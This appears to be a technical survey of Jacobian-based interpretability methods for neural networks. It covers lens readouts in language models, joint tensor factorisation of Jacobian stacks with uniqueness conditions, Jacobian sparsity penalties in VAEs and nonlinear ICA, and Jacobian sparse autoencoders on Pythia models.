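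An experiment that doesn't use the lens supports the boundary about a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a blend of two names and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation moved smoothly between the two countries, but from about 38% of the model's depth it jumped from one to the other. This doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing to read. Hoel also objects that Gurnee and colleagues chose their layer boundaries after seeing the results, and the team partly concedes this for the boundary near the output.

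The restriction to single tokens is easier to fix. "Blackmail" is two tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens can show only "black". For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens that needs no Jacobians. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a word without using it, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w. The word's vector is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

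where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all words' passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse covariance whitens the activations, as in the formula that Franco and colleagues derived for attention heads.

The link with the Jacobian lens is Stein's lemma, which applies when the activation x has a Gaussian distribution and g is a differentiable function of it:

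E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

If g is the probability that the model outputs the word next, the left side is an average gradient, much like a lens vector, and the right side can be computed from activations and probabilities alone. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two methods don't agree exactly. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as words grew longer. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the answer too early, and someone has to list its words in advance.

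Even with a perfect vocabulary, the readout would be an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also found readouts at some positions that they could not interpret.

### Reproductions on open models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. The multilingual results and the correction of typing errors replicated. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The tests on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, and Nanda says the cause could be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. The layers also divided less clearly than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

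The most awkward result came from the two-step questions, where swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris differ by a simple shift in direction. Qwen could then combine "French" with "capital city" without using "France" as an intermediate step. The evidence that a lens vector is a step in the model's reasoning is therefore stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

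*JLence* reimplements the method on a single Mac for smaller models, covering Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its derivatives were within 1 or 2% of estimates made by slightly changing the activations. This checks the calculation but not the interpretation of the vectors.

Nanda's broadest reservation is that the lens finds variables but not algorithms. It can show that "spider" is present and that the answer depends on it, but not how the model got from webs to spiders. A mean over prompts is poorly suited to that question because averaging removes what is specific to each prompt. Golden's detached Jacobian, by contrast, is exact but only for one prompt.

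Qwen may be a partial exception. Its vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and Nanda and his collaborators noticed that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or to keep a poem rhyming. They think the tokens may mark a procedure for working out what kind of text the model is reading. The results are preliminary, and subtracting a vector can also impair a model in ways unrelated to the token it is named after.

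## Factorising a stack of Jacobians jointly

A joint factorisation keeps the Jacobian of every sampled input and fits one set of input and output directions to all of them. It distinguishes features using the effects that vary from input to input, which the Jacobian lens averages away.

Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens (2014), in *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information*, developed the method for system identification, in which engineers model a physical system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. Such a model may consist of several polynomials in several variables, with many mixed terms such as x₁²x₂ that make it hard to understand. Dreesen and colleagues rewrite it as

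f(x) = W g(Vᵀx),

which is a network with one hidden layer, except that each hidden unit k has its own function gₖ. They call this decoupling, because each gₖ depends on a single number, Vₖ·x. As in the one-hidden-layer networks described earlier, the Jacobian at an input xₛ is

J(xₛ) = Σₖ Hₛₖ WₖVₖᵀ, with Hₛₖ = gₖ′(Vₖ·xₛ).

The number Hₛₖ is the gate of unit k at input s. The method finds W, V and H from the Jacobians alone:

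1. Compute the Jacobian at N inputs.
2. Stack these m × n matrices into a three-way array of size m × n × N.
3. Compute a CP decomposition, which writes the array as a sum of r terms. Each term is the product of three vectors: an output direction Wₖ, an input direction Vₖ and a list of N gates.
4. Repeat step 3 with different values of r, and keep the smallest one that reproduces the array up to rounding error.
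5. Fit the coefficients of each gₖ to known outputs of f, using the W and V from step 3.

A common algorithm for step 3 is alternating least squares. With any two of V, H and W fixed, finding the best third is an ordinary linear regression. The algorithm solves for each in turn, repeating the cycle until the error stops falling.

Each term has the same two directions at every input, and only its gate changes. Gates can be negative, so opposite slopes, such as those of x² at 1 and −1, stay distinct.

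### Separating two features

A single Jacobian does not determine W and V. If J = WDVᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of gates, then J also equals (WM)(M⁻¹DVᵀ) for any invertible matrix M. The SVD picks one of these factorisations by requiring perpendicular directions. A second Jacobian makes this requirement unnecessary, because the same W and V must fit both matrices.

Suppose J₁ = WD₁Vᵀ and J₂ = WD₂Vᵀ, and all these matrices are invertible. Then W cancels from the product

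J₂⁻¹J₁ = (Vᵀ)⁻¹ D₂⁻¹D₁ Vᵀ.

Each input direction Vₖ is a left eigenvector of this product, so multiplying the product by Vₖᵀ from the left only rescales Vₖᵀ. The eigenvalue is the ratio of that feature's gates at the two inputs. If every feature has a different ratio, the eigenvectors are unique apart from their length and sign.

In the earlier two-feature layer, the input directions are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.866), at 0 and 60 degrees, and the output directions are perpendicular. With gates of (2, 1) at one input and (1, 2) at another,

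J₂⁻¹J₁ = [[2, 0], [−0.866, 0.5]].

Multiplying from the left by a₁ gives 2a₁, and by a₂ gives 0.5a₂. The left eigenvectors are therefore the two features, at 0 and 60 degrees. The SVD of a single Jacobian could not recover them, and neither could the average of JᵀJ. The output directions are the right eigenvectors of J₁J₂⁻¹. Their eigenvalues are also 2 and 0.5, so each output direction can be matched to the input direction with the same eigenvalue.

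Some arbitrary choices remain. Doubling Vₖ and halving Wₖ, flipping the signs of both, or reordering the features does not change the reconstructed Jacobians. But these choices apply to all inputs at once, so no input needs to be aligned with any other.

The calculation fails when the gates vary in proportion. If they are (2, 1) at one input and (4, 2) at the other, J₂ is twice J₁ and J₂⁻¹J₁ is half the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector. A third input with gates (6, 3) would not help. The method cannot separate two features that always occur together in the same ratio, but it can still find the plane they span. Dreesen and colleagues suggest a related decomposition that uses blocks instead of single directions for groups of variables that belong together.

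Nearly proportional gates make the recovered features sensitive to small errors. With gates of (2, 1) and (1, 2), raising the lower left entry of J₂⁻¹J₁ by 0.05 moves the second recovered feature from 60 to 61.5 degrees. With gates of (2, 1) and (2, 1.1), the same error moves it to 88 degrees, because the eigenvalues are then 1 and 0.91. Eigenvectors with close eigenvalues are as sensitive to error as singular vectors with near-equal singular values. Here, though, adding inputs at which the two features behave differently remedies the problem.

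In a ReLU network, gates are 0 or 1, so two units are inseparable if they switch on and off together at every sampled input. This includes any two units that are always on in the sample. Sampling more inputs of the same kind would not separate them.

### How many features the method can separate

With more than two Jacobians, the CP decomposition replaces the eigenvector calculation and no longer needs invertible matrices. Joseph Kruskal gave a condition for its uniqueness in 1977. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent, so that no column in the set is a combination of the others. If k_V, k_W and k_H are the Kruskal ranks of V, W and H, an exact decomposition into r terms is unique up to scale and order whenever

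k_V + k_W + k_H ≥ 2r + 2.

This condition fails when two features have proportional gates. H then has two proportional columns, so k_H is 1. The other two ranks are at most r, so the sum is at most 2r + 1.

With at least r randomly chosen inputs, and with W and V in general position, the condition usually simplifies to

min(n, r) + min(m, r) ≥ r + 2.

If there are no more features than input dimensions, two outputs are enough. The condition also allows more features than input dimensions, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane with perpendicular output directions. Those features could not be identified from the average of JᵀJ. Here n is 2, while m and r are 3, so both sides of the condition equal 5. A joint factorisation therefore recovers all three features if their gates vary independently.

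Dreesen and colleagues tested the exact case on small polynomials. In one example with two hidden functions, Jacobians at two inputs were enough. The hidden weight vectors were (−2, −2) and (3, −1), and the software returned (−512.1, 170.7) and (−31.6, −31.6), which are the same two directions in the opposite order and at different scales. Another example had three inputs, three outputs and four hidden functions, the most the condition allows for this size. The reconstructed polynomials matched the originals with relative errors below 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

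For a map between two layers of GPT-2 small, the condition covers up to 1,534 features. That is about twice as many as the average of JᵀJ can give, but far fewer than a typical SAE dictionary has.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a factorisation that fails it may still be unique. The three-unit network from the first section, which has two inputs and two outputs, fails it and does have more than one solution. Its units have V₁ = W₁ = (1, 0), V₂ = W₂ = (0, 1) and V₃ = W₃ = (1, 1). With d = (1, −1),

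W₃V₃ᵀ = 2W₁V₁ᵀ + 2W₂V₂ᵀ − ddᵀ.

We can therefore replace unit 3 with the pair (d, d), adjust the gates and reproduce every Jacobian exactly. For instance, gates of (1, 0, 1) become (3, 2, −1). This factorisation has the right number of terms, but one of its directions is perpendicular to the corresponding direction in the network.

Even when the solution is unique, the algorithm may not find it. Dreesen and colleagues point out that the optimisation can stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error. Kruskal's theorem applies only if the error reaches zero.

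The guarantee is also easiest to satisfy for a network with one hidden layer, where it is least useful because anyone with access to the network can read W and V directly from its weights. A joint factorisation is more useful when only the function is available, as in system identification, or when the map passes through several layers. But a map through several layers generally has no exact decomposition with one term per feature, and the theorem does not cover what an approximate decomposition will find.

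### Adding second derivatives

One way to rule out false solutions is to use more information about the function. Dreesen, De Geeter and Ishteva (2018), in *Decoupling multivariate functions using second-order information and tensors*, add the Hessian, the array of second derivatives. For a decoupled function it is

∂²fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₗ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ gₖ″(Vₖ·x) VⱼₖVₗₖ.

Each input direction Vₖ now occurs twice, which restricts the possible solutions. Stacking the Hessians at N inputs gives a four-way array. The method fits this array and the Jacobian array together, with the same W and V in both, by minimising a weighted sum of the two squared errors.

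The gain from using Hessians is clearest for functions with one output. Each Jacobian is then a single row, so the stack is an ordinary matrix, and its factorisation is ambiguous in the same way as that of a single Jacobian. In a test with two variables and two hidden functions, Hessians at 200 random points recovered the hidden weights, which the Jacobians could not determine.

Derivatives at random points can guarantee recovery for such a single-output network if its r hidden units have linearly independent weight vectors. Every gradient is a combination of these vectors, so gradients at r random inputs are typically enough to find the subspace these vectors span, but not the vectors themselves. Hessians at two inputs then identify the vectors within that subspace, through the same eigenvector calculation as before, if the ratio of the second derivatives gₖ″ at the two inputs differs between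 units. *Tensor-based Multi-layer Decoupling* (De Jonghe, Usevich and colleagues, 2026) relates decoupling to this search for an active subspace and cites Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2021) on identifying shallow networks from few samples.

Second derivatives also help when there are several outputs. For two inputs, two outputs and three hidden functions, Dreesen and colleagues got the wrong directions from the Jacobians, despite fitting them with an error of order 10⁻¹¹, and the right directions from the Hessians.

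With four hidden functions, even using the Hessians led to a solution with zero error but the wrong W and V. The recovered second derivatives still varied linearly with Vₖ·x, as those of a cubic polynomial should, so the solution looked like a valid decoupling.

Two cubic polynomials in two variables have 18 coefficients besides their constant terms. In a decoupling, each hidden function contributes five free numbers: one for its input direction, one for its output direction and three for its own coefficients. Four hidden functions therefore have 20 free numbers to match 18 coefficients, so many decouplings describe the same polynomials. No method could recover the original decoupling from the polynomials alone.

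De Jonghe and colleagues cite a more general result, that a polynomial decoupling without constant terms is almost always unique for up to mn hidden functions. That would allow four functions in this example, so the result must also depend on the degree of the polynomials. With polynomials of degree 4, 28 coefficients would constrain 24 free numbers.

Second derivatives have two drawbacks for neural networks. In a ReLU network, they are zero inside each linear region and undefined at the borders between regions, so they add no information. They also take up far more memory than first derivatives. A map with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 first derivatives at each input point but about 453 million second derivatives.

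### Tying the gates to the directions

Another remedy uses the fact that a hidden unit's gate in a real network depends only on Vₖ·x. An ordinary CP decomposition ignores this and treats the unit's N gates as unrelated numbers. The false solution for the three-unit network breaks this rule. It gives the unit with direction (1, 0) a gate of 3 at the input (1, 1) and 1 at (1, −2), although Vₖ·x is 1 at both. In the true solution, the gate is 1 at both inputs.

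The rule matters even more when the data are noisy or the decomposition is only approximate. Dreesen and colleagues left noise as an open question in 2014. De Jonghe and Ishteva (2025), in *Non-parametric B-spline decoupling of multivariate functions*, explain that once the error is above zero or the solution is not unique, nothing forces the gates to follow from the directions. They enforce the rule with splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces:

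1. Update W, V and H in turn by least squares, as in an ordinary CP decomposition.
2. For each unit k, fit a spline to the N points (Vₖ·xₛ, Hₛₖ).
3. Replace the gates with the values of the spline, and start again.

The method also fits the outputs f(xₛ), because derivatives contain no information about constant terms. A parameter λ weights the outputs relative to the Jacobians.

De Jonghe and Ishteva tested this on a function with two inputs, two outputs and three hidden functions built from sines and cosines, for which the CP decomposition is not unique. They ran the method 30 times per setting, with 100 new sample points each time. With cubic splines that had at least 12 adjustable coefficients, the output error fell below 1%. They conclude that such runs recover the original system or come close to it. But they measured errors in the Jacobians and outputs, not the angles between the recovered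 and true directions. The four-function example shows that these errors can be negligible even when the directions are wrong.

A second test used three monotonic hidden functions, with three inputs and three outputs. Kruskal's condition normally holds for this size, but without a further constraint, all the recovered functions were monotonic in only 7 to 16 of 30 runs, depending on the number of spline coefficients. Forcing the spline coefficients of the derivative to be non-negative guaranteed increasing functions and reduced the error in the Jacobians. The same constraint would suit a ReLU network, whose gates are never negative.

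Choosing the number of terms is also harder when the fit is approximate. In the exact case, the error drops to rounding error at the right r. With noise there may be no clear drop, and adding terms does not always help. De Jonghe and colleagues decoupled a single-output model of the Silverbox, a standard benchmark in system identification, using between two and six hidden functions. With an earlier algorithm by Zniyed and colleagues, the error grew noticeably as they added functions. A larger decoupling can always reproduce a smaller one by leaving functions unused, so the growing error suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than a limit of the model. De Jonghe and colleagues' own algorithm was more stable.

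### Networks with several layers

A deeper network does not fit the CP form with one term per hidden unit, because the directions that a unit contributes depend on which units in other layers are active. With two hidden layers, the Jacobian at input s is

J(xₛ) = W₂ D₂⁽ˢ⁾ W₁ D₁⁽ˢ⁾ W₀,

where the D matrices hold the gates of each layer, and W₀, W₁ and W₂ are now whole weight matrices that do not depend on the input. One could still write this as a CP decomposition with one term for every pair of units from the two layers. But each direction would then appear in many terms, so k_V and k_W would both be 1 and Kruskal's condition would fail.

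De Jonghe and colleagues instead factorise the stack in the layered form, called a ParaTuck decomposition. This is the same as CP with one hidden layer, but has an extra ambiguity with two or more. At any input, we can double all the gates in the first layer and halve all those in the second without changing the Jacobian. This scaling can differ from input to input, so we can no longer compare a unit's gates across inputs or work out its function from them.

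Tying the gates to the directions solves this problem too. De Jonghe and colleagues require each unit's gates to be the derivative of a single polynomial, so any remaining scale factor must be the same for all inputs. They update the weights and gates layer by layer from the input. They start with a very small λ, so that the Jacobians dominate the fit, and multiply it by 100 after each complete fit until performance on validation data gets worse.

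The method was tested on three artificial functions with two hidden layers, given 30 sample points and the correct numbers of units and polynomial degrees. Over 30 runs, the average error in the outputs was about 1% for each function. As with the spline method, these results show that the factorisation reproduces the function, but not that it finds the original weights. The method also has no counterpart to the Kruskal condition for establishing when the weights are unique.

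### Compressing trained networks

Tests on trained networks have so far focused mainly on compression, in which a decoupled function with fewer parameters replaces part of a network. De Jonghe and colleagues did this for a ReLU network that recognises MNIST handwritten digits with 95.6% accuracy. They computed Jacobians at 200 images for a part of the network with 80 inputs and 10 outputs. Replacing this part removed about 82% of its parameters and lowered the network's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points.

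On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, replacing a part of the network with 512 inputs and keeping only about 3.8% of its parameters lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points from 89.1%. At similarly strong compression, a replacement with two hidden layers did better than one with a single layer of ten units, though each result comes from only five runs.

*Robust Basis Spline Decoupling for the Compression of Transformer Models* (De Jonghe, Pham and Ishteva, 2026) applies the spline method to small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The method replaces the MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. In a first test on MNIST, the block had 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 256 hidden units, and the stack contained 128 Jacobians.

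In the earlier algorithms, polynomial gates gave poor accuracy at every setting, and the spline version broke down when the number of terms was 64, the same as the number of inputs and outputs. The robust version is more stable because it rescales the directions in W and V to length 1 in every round and penalises large weights and spline coefficients.

In the robust version, the spline replacement can match the Jacobians well and still produce wrong outputs. This happened with λ at 10⁻⁶, and the transformer's accuracy collapsed as a result. With λ at 0.25, the replacement matched both the Jacobians and the outputs, and accuracy was stable.

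The spline method compresses a whole transformer by replacing its MLP blocks one at a time and retraining the network briefly after each replacement. Starting with the last block worked better than starting with the first. On USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, a transformer with 668,650 parameters had an accuracy of 94.77%. The spline method removed 21.5% of the parameters and kept accuracy at 94.75%, while a method based on the SVD removed 19.6% and reached 94.68%. With 55.1% removed, the spline method reached 94.41%, while DRONE, another low-rank method, removed 52.4% and reached 94.39%. The spline method removed slightly more parameters in both comparisons, but the differences in accuracy are tiny.

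None of these compression experiments shows that the recovered directions are interpretable features. They measure accuracy and size, not what the directions respond to or whether a second sample of inputs would give the same ones. The number of terms was chosen for compression, not to estimate how many features the network has. In the MNIST transformer, the replacement had at most 120 hidden units in place of 256, so its directions cannot match the original units one to one. Even an exact factorisation into all 256 would fall outside Kruskal's condition, which covers at most 126 terms for a block of this size. Retraining also changes the directions the factorisation found.

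A test for learned features would also need the control with randomised weights, because a joint factorisation could recover W and V from a random network with one hidden layer as well as from a trained one.

Large language models would also require much larger arrays. The Fashion-MNIST stack had about a million entries, while 1,000 Jacobians the size of Golden's maps for Llama 3.2 3B would have 9.4 billion. Projecting every Jacobian onto the same 50 input and 50 output directions would reduce this to 2.5 million. But Kruskal's condition could then guarantee a unique factorisation for at most 98 features, and the projection would discard any feature outside the chosen directions.

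## Learning a dictionary in which every Jacobian is sparse

A joint factorisation is guaranteed to be unique only for a limited number of features. Sparse autoencoders can have far larger dictionaries, but many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well. The Jacobian offers a way to choose between them. Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian in a given pair of bases measures how strongly input feature j affects output feature i. If each feature affects only a few others, most of these entries should be close to zero in the right bases.

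The usual penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The sum of squares would not work, because rotating a basis never changes it. For example, if the Jacobian is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, its singular values are equal, so the SVD does not determine its singular vectors. Its absolute entries add up to 2. If we rotate only the input basis by 45 degrees, every entry becomes 0.71 or −0.71 and the total rises to 2.83, so the penalty rules out this rotation. But if we rotate both bases together, the matrix is still the identity and the total stays at 2.

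At a single input, the penalty can't improve on the SVD. Rotating either basis leaves the singular values unchanged, and the sum of a matrix's absolute entries is always at least the sum of its singular values. The singular vectors reach that minimum because they make the matrix diagonal. Choosing the sparsest pair of perpendicular bases separately at each input would therefore return the singular vectors, with the same arbitrary rotations when singular values are equal.

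So sparsity needs a further constraint. We can fix one of the two bases in advance, as with the pixels of an image, or require the same bases at every input. Suppose that at a second input the second feature is off, so the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). In the original bases, the absolute entries of the two Jacobians add up to 3. Rotating both bases by 45 degrees leaves the first Jacobian's total at 2 but raises the second's from 1 to 2, so the original bases have the lower combined total. Sparse autoencoders add another constraint by requiring the activations themselves to be sparse in the dictionary.

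### Rotating the hidden layers

An early proposal on an online forum inserts a rotation matrix and its inverse between two layers of a trained network, which leaves the network's function unchanged. It then adjusts this rotation, which is the same for every input, until the Jacobian is sparse on average over the training inputs. For the first layer, the fixed basis is the pixels. Once a rotation of the first hidden layer makes its Jacobian sparse, the procedure keeps that rotation and moves on to the next layer.

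Instead of the L1 norm, the proposal minimises

−Σᵢⱼ 1 / (|Jᵢⱼ| + 0.1),

which rewards entries close to zero much more than entries that are merely small. The identity matrix scores −21.8, and rotating only its input basis by 45 degrees worsens this to −5.0. To search over rotations by gradient descent, the method adjusts an unrestricted square matrix B and takes the matrix exponential of B − Bᵀ, which is always a rotation.

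On a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits, a rough version of the method made the middle layer's Jacobian visibly sparser but hardly changed those of the first and last layers. A useful test, suggested by one reader, is to compute a hidden layer's basis twice, once from the step into it and once from the step out of it, and see whether the two agree. A basis that only simplifies one step would probably fail this test.

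The main objection was that a rotation cannot handle superposition. Rotating a layer with 100 dimensions gives only 100 perpendicular directions, so if the layer represents 500 features, they cannot each have their own axis. Another participant in the discussion replied that two features sharing a direction might function as one feature in the network, even if people would call them two.

That reply doesn't work when the network can still distinguish the features. Suppose two features never occur together and share a single number. The network can store the first as a large positive offset plus its strength and the second as a large negative offset plus its strength. A later layer can then identify the feature from the sign and recover its strength by removing the offset. Sharing can be useful even when features occasionally occur together. Two independent features that each occur on 5% of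 inputs coincide on only 0.25%.

The objection applies to any invertible change of basis, because a basis has only as many directions as there are dimensions. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions avoids this problem. Its entries also don't have to be perpendicular, unlike the directions given by a rotation or the SVD.

### Penalising the Jacobian of an image generator

*Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) applies the L1 penalty while training a network, rather than to a finished one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an image x into a probability distribution over a short vector z, and a generator g, which turns z back into an image. The entries of z are called latents. Ideally, each latent controls one thing in the image.

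The variant called the β-VAE already contains an implicit penalty on the squared entries of the generator's Jacobian. The penalty weights the columns differently, so unlike a plain sum of squares it does prefer some rotations, and it tends to align the latents with the right singular vectors. When two singular values are equal, it can't choose between rotations of their singular vectors. Rhodes and Lee therefore add an L1 term. In effect, training minimises

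−E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)) + γ E‖J_g(z)‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the generator reconstructs the image. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard Gaussian, and γ controls the new penalty. The outputs here are pixels, so only the latents can rotate, which rules out the joint rotation that left the identity matrix unchanged.

The clearest test uses images of three identical black dots on a white background. Moving one dot changes the image by as much as moving another, so the singular values are equal by symmetry. The columns of the Jacobian mixed the movements of several dots in the ordinary β-VAE, but with the L1 penalty individual columns moved individual dots. The penalty also separated the arms better in images made of four photographs of a robot arm. On patches of natural photographs, it gave columns that changed only a small area.

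However, these columns did not keep the same meaning across the dataset. Rhodes and Lee scored the latents with two standard measures of how well latents match known factors, such as the position of a dot. They computed both on samples whose factors all lay within a chosen distance of a random centre. The L1 model scored significantly higher than the β-VAE when that distance was 1% of each factor's range, but their scores were indistinguishable when the samples covered the whole range. Rhodes and Lee explain that a latent may follow one dot in one part of the dataset and a different dot elsewhere.

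This failure is hard to avoid with the three-dot images. If two identical dots trade places by moving half a circle around each other, the final image is the same as the first, but the dots' labels have swapped. So no labelling of the dots can be both consistent and continuous over all images, much as no choice of sign could be continuous around the circle in the earlier example. A dataset with distinguishable objects would be a better test of whether a local penalty can lead to global features.

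The method is also slow. It estimates the Jacobian by changing each latent slightly and rerunning the generator, so training time grows with the number of latents. With ten latents, training took about 2.5 hours instead of 45 minutes. Rhodes and Lee also expect no particular benefit on images where the main factors all affect the same pixels, such as photographs of a single robot arm.

### When sparsity determines the answer

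A sparse enough Jacobian can leave only one solution. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) proves this for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that the observed variables are an unknown function of independent hidden sources, x = f(s). Without further assumptions, infinitely many functions fit the same data, and the sources inferred from them can be mixtures of the true ones.

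The theorem counts the nonzero positions of the Jacobian of f, where a position counts if its entry is nonzero for at least one value of s. It makes four assumptions:

1. The function f is smooth and invertible, and so is its inverse. There are therefore as many observed variables as sources.
2. The Jacobian varies enough from point to point. The rows for each observed variable must span every direction that its nonzero positions allow, and a technical condition excludes accidental cancellations.
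3. The estimated function has no more nonzero positions in its Jacobian than the true one.
4. For every source, there is a set of observed variables that have only that source in common. This is called structural sparsity.

Under these assumptions, the estimated sources match the true ones, apart from their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear.

Suppose x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Every observed variable mixes two sources, but x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. Structural sparsity therefore holds. It would fail if all three variables depended on all three sources.

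The idea behind the proof is that mixing the true sources makes the Jacobian denser. For example, rotating two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so the rotation can't be detected from their statistics alone. But if each original source affected only one observed variable, each rotated source affects both.

Zheng and colleagues trained invertible networks on artificial data and measured the correlation between the estimated and true sources. When the data satisfied the assumptions, the correlation was higher than for a baseline without them, and it stayed stable as the number of sources grew, while the baseline's fell. On images of triangles, the four estimated sources seemed to control rotation, width, height and grey level.

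The experiments don't test quite the same condition as the theorem, though. Assumption 3 concerns the Jacobian of f, while the training penalty is the L1 norm of the Jacobian of the estimated inverse. A sparse matrix can have a dense inverse. In the three-source example, three of the Jacobian's nine entries are zero, but if the other six are all 1, its inverse has no zeros. The data with sparse structure also met several other constraints, so sparsity alone may not explain the advantage.

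Zheng and colleagues give an example in which structural sparsity fails. If several microphones stand close together in a crowded safari park, every recording picks up nearly every animal. Their theorem guarantees nothing about any source if even one breaks the condition. In *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, Zheng and Zhang (2023) prove that the sources that meet the condition can still be identified if the others depend on an additional variable, such as a class label, that takes enough different values. They also allow more observed variables than sources, as in a photograph with millions of pixels and a few dozen objects.

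A language model in superposition has the opposite problem, with more features than dimensions. The function from features to activations is then not invertible, so neither result applies. In a language model, a connection between two features may also be zero on most tokens and nonzero on a few, and the theorem counts such a connection as nonzero. Jacobian sparsity is one of several kinds of structure that can identify sources, and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that some results based on the Jacobian don't require the sources to be statistically independent. For language models, however, Jacobian sparsity is a plausible criterion but is not guaranteed to identify the features.

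### Two autoencoders around one layer

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) apply the criterion to the MLP layers of a transformer. They train one SAE on a layer's input x and another on its output y. Both are top-k SAEs, which keep the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. In most experiments, k is 32.

Let s_x and s_y be the two sparse vectors of latents. The function that connects them is

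s_y = e_y(f(d_x(τ_k(s_x)))).

Reading from the inside out, τ_k keeps the k largest latents, d_x decodes them into an MLP input, f is the MLP itself, and e_y encodes its output. If J is the Jacobian of this function, training minimises

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions and MSE is the mean squared error. At most k² entries of J are nonzero, so the last term is λ times their average absolute value. With λ = 0, the result is two ordinary SAEs.

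Training restricts the solution by using the same two dictionaries for every token. Keeping only k latents also distinguishes between solutions that differ by a joint rotation, because rotating a sparse vector usually makes it dense. Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. Otherwise, training could reduce J without changing the reconstruction by shortening the input decoder's directions and enlarging its latents to match.

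With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to compute. But τ_k makes the derivative zero with respect to every inactive input latent, and the second SAE does the same for its inactive outputs, so only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token need to be computed.

There is also a direct formula for these entries. An MLP of the kind used in GPT-2 computes y = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, so

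J_active = E W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ D.

The columns of D are the decoder directions of the k active input latents, the rows of E are the encoder directions of the k active output latents, and z = W₁x̂ + b₁ is the input to the activation function φ. This is the earlier one-hidden-layer Jacobian in new coordinates, with φ′(z) as the gates. Computing it takes three matrix multiplications and a few operations that need less compute.

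On Pythia 70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE. Training two standard SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds about 9% to the time needed to train a pair.

At first, Farnik and colleagues fed the first SAE's reconstruction x̂ into the MLP and trained the second SAE on the output. Training was unstable because the second SAE's training data changed whenever the first SAE did, and were meaningless early in training. They switched to feeding the MLP the real activation x, so that both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the model.

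Transcoders are a related method that replaces the MLP with a much wider one whose hidden layer is sparse. This isolates pieces of the computation but doesn't give sparse connections between input and output features.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

No entry between two active latents is exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed small thresholds such as 0.01. In layer 15 of Pythia 410M, the penalty greatly reduced this number compared with standard SAEs. They trained the SAEs on the Pile, a large text collection, and measured sparsity on 10 million tokens from C4, a separate web-text dataset. The sparsity carries over to new text, although this doesn't mean that each connection is right.

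A low count of entries above a threshold can mean that all the entries have shrunk. To check this, Farnik and colleagues computed several norms of the Jacobian in Pythia 70M. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms by the same proportion, while greater sparsity would preserve the largest entries and mainly lower the L1 and L2 norms. The Jacobian got slightly smaller, but most of the change came from greater sparsity.

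Small values of λ had little effect. Larger values made the Jacobian sparser but eventually made the reconstructions worse, and above λ = 1 all the quality measures deteriorated on Pythia 70M and 160M. The best compromise was at about 0.5 for Pythia 410M and 1 for Pythia 70M. Compared with standard SAEs, these values made the Jacobian far sparser, while replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more.

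The earlier two-feature layer, with input directions a₁ and a₂ at 0 and 60 degrees and perpendicular output directions, shows why Jacobian sparsity and activation sparsity can conflict. If the dictionary contains a₁ and a₂, adding a₁ to the activation also activates the second feature at half strength, so the Jacobian has no zeros. Dictionary directions at −30 and 90 degrees make the Jacobian diagonal whatever the gates are, because each is perpendicular to one of the features. But if the activations are usually multiples of either a₁ or a₂, the first dictionary can reconstruct them with one active latent, while the second needs two. The conflict arises when the directions that the layer processes separately, which the Jacobian penalty favours, differ from those that occur separately in the activations, which activation sparsity favours.

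Almost all of the loss in quality occurred in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues do not explain why. One possible cause is that the Jacobian depends on the input SAE's decoder, whose directions have a fixed length, and on the output SAE's encoder, which has no such restriction. Shrinking the output encoder reduces the penalty but makes the reconstruction of y too small.

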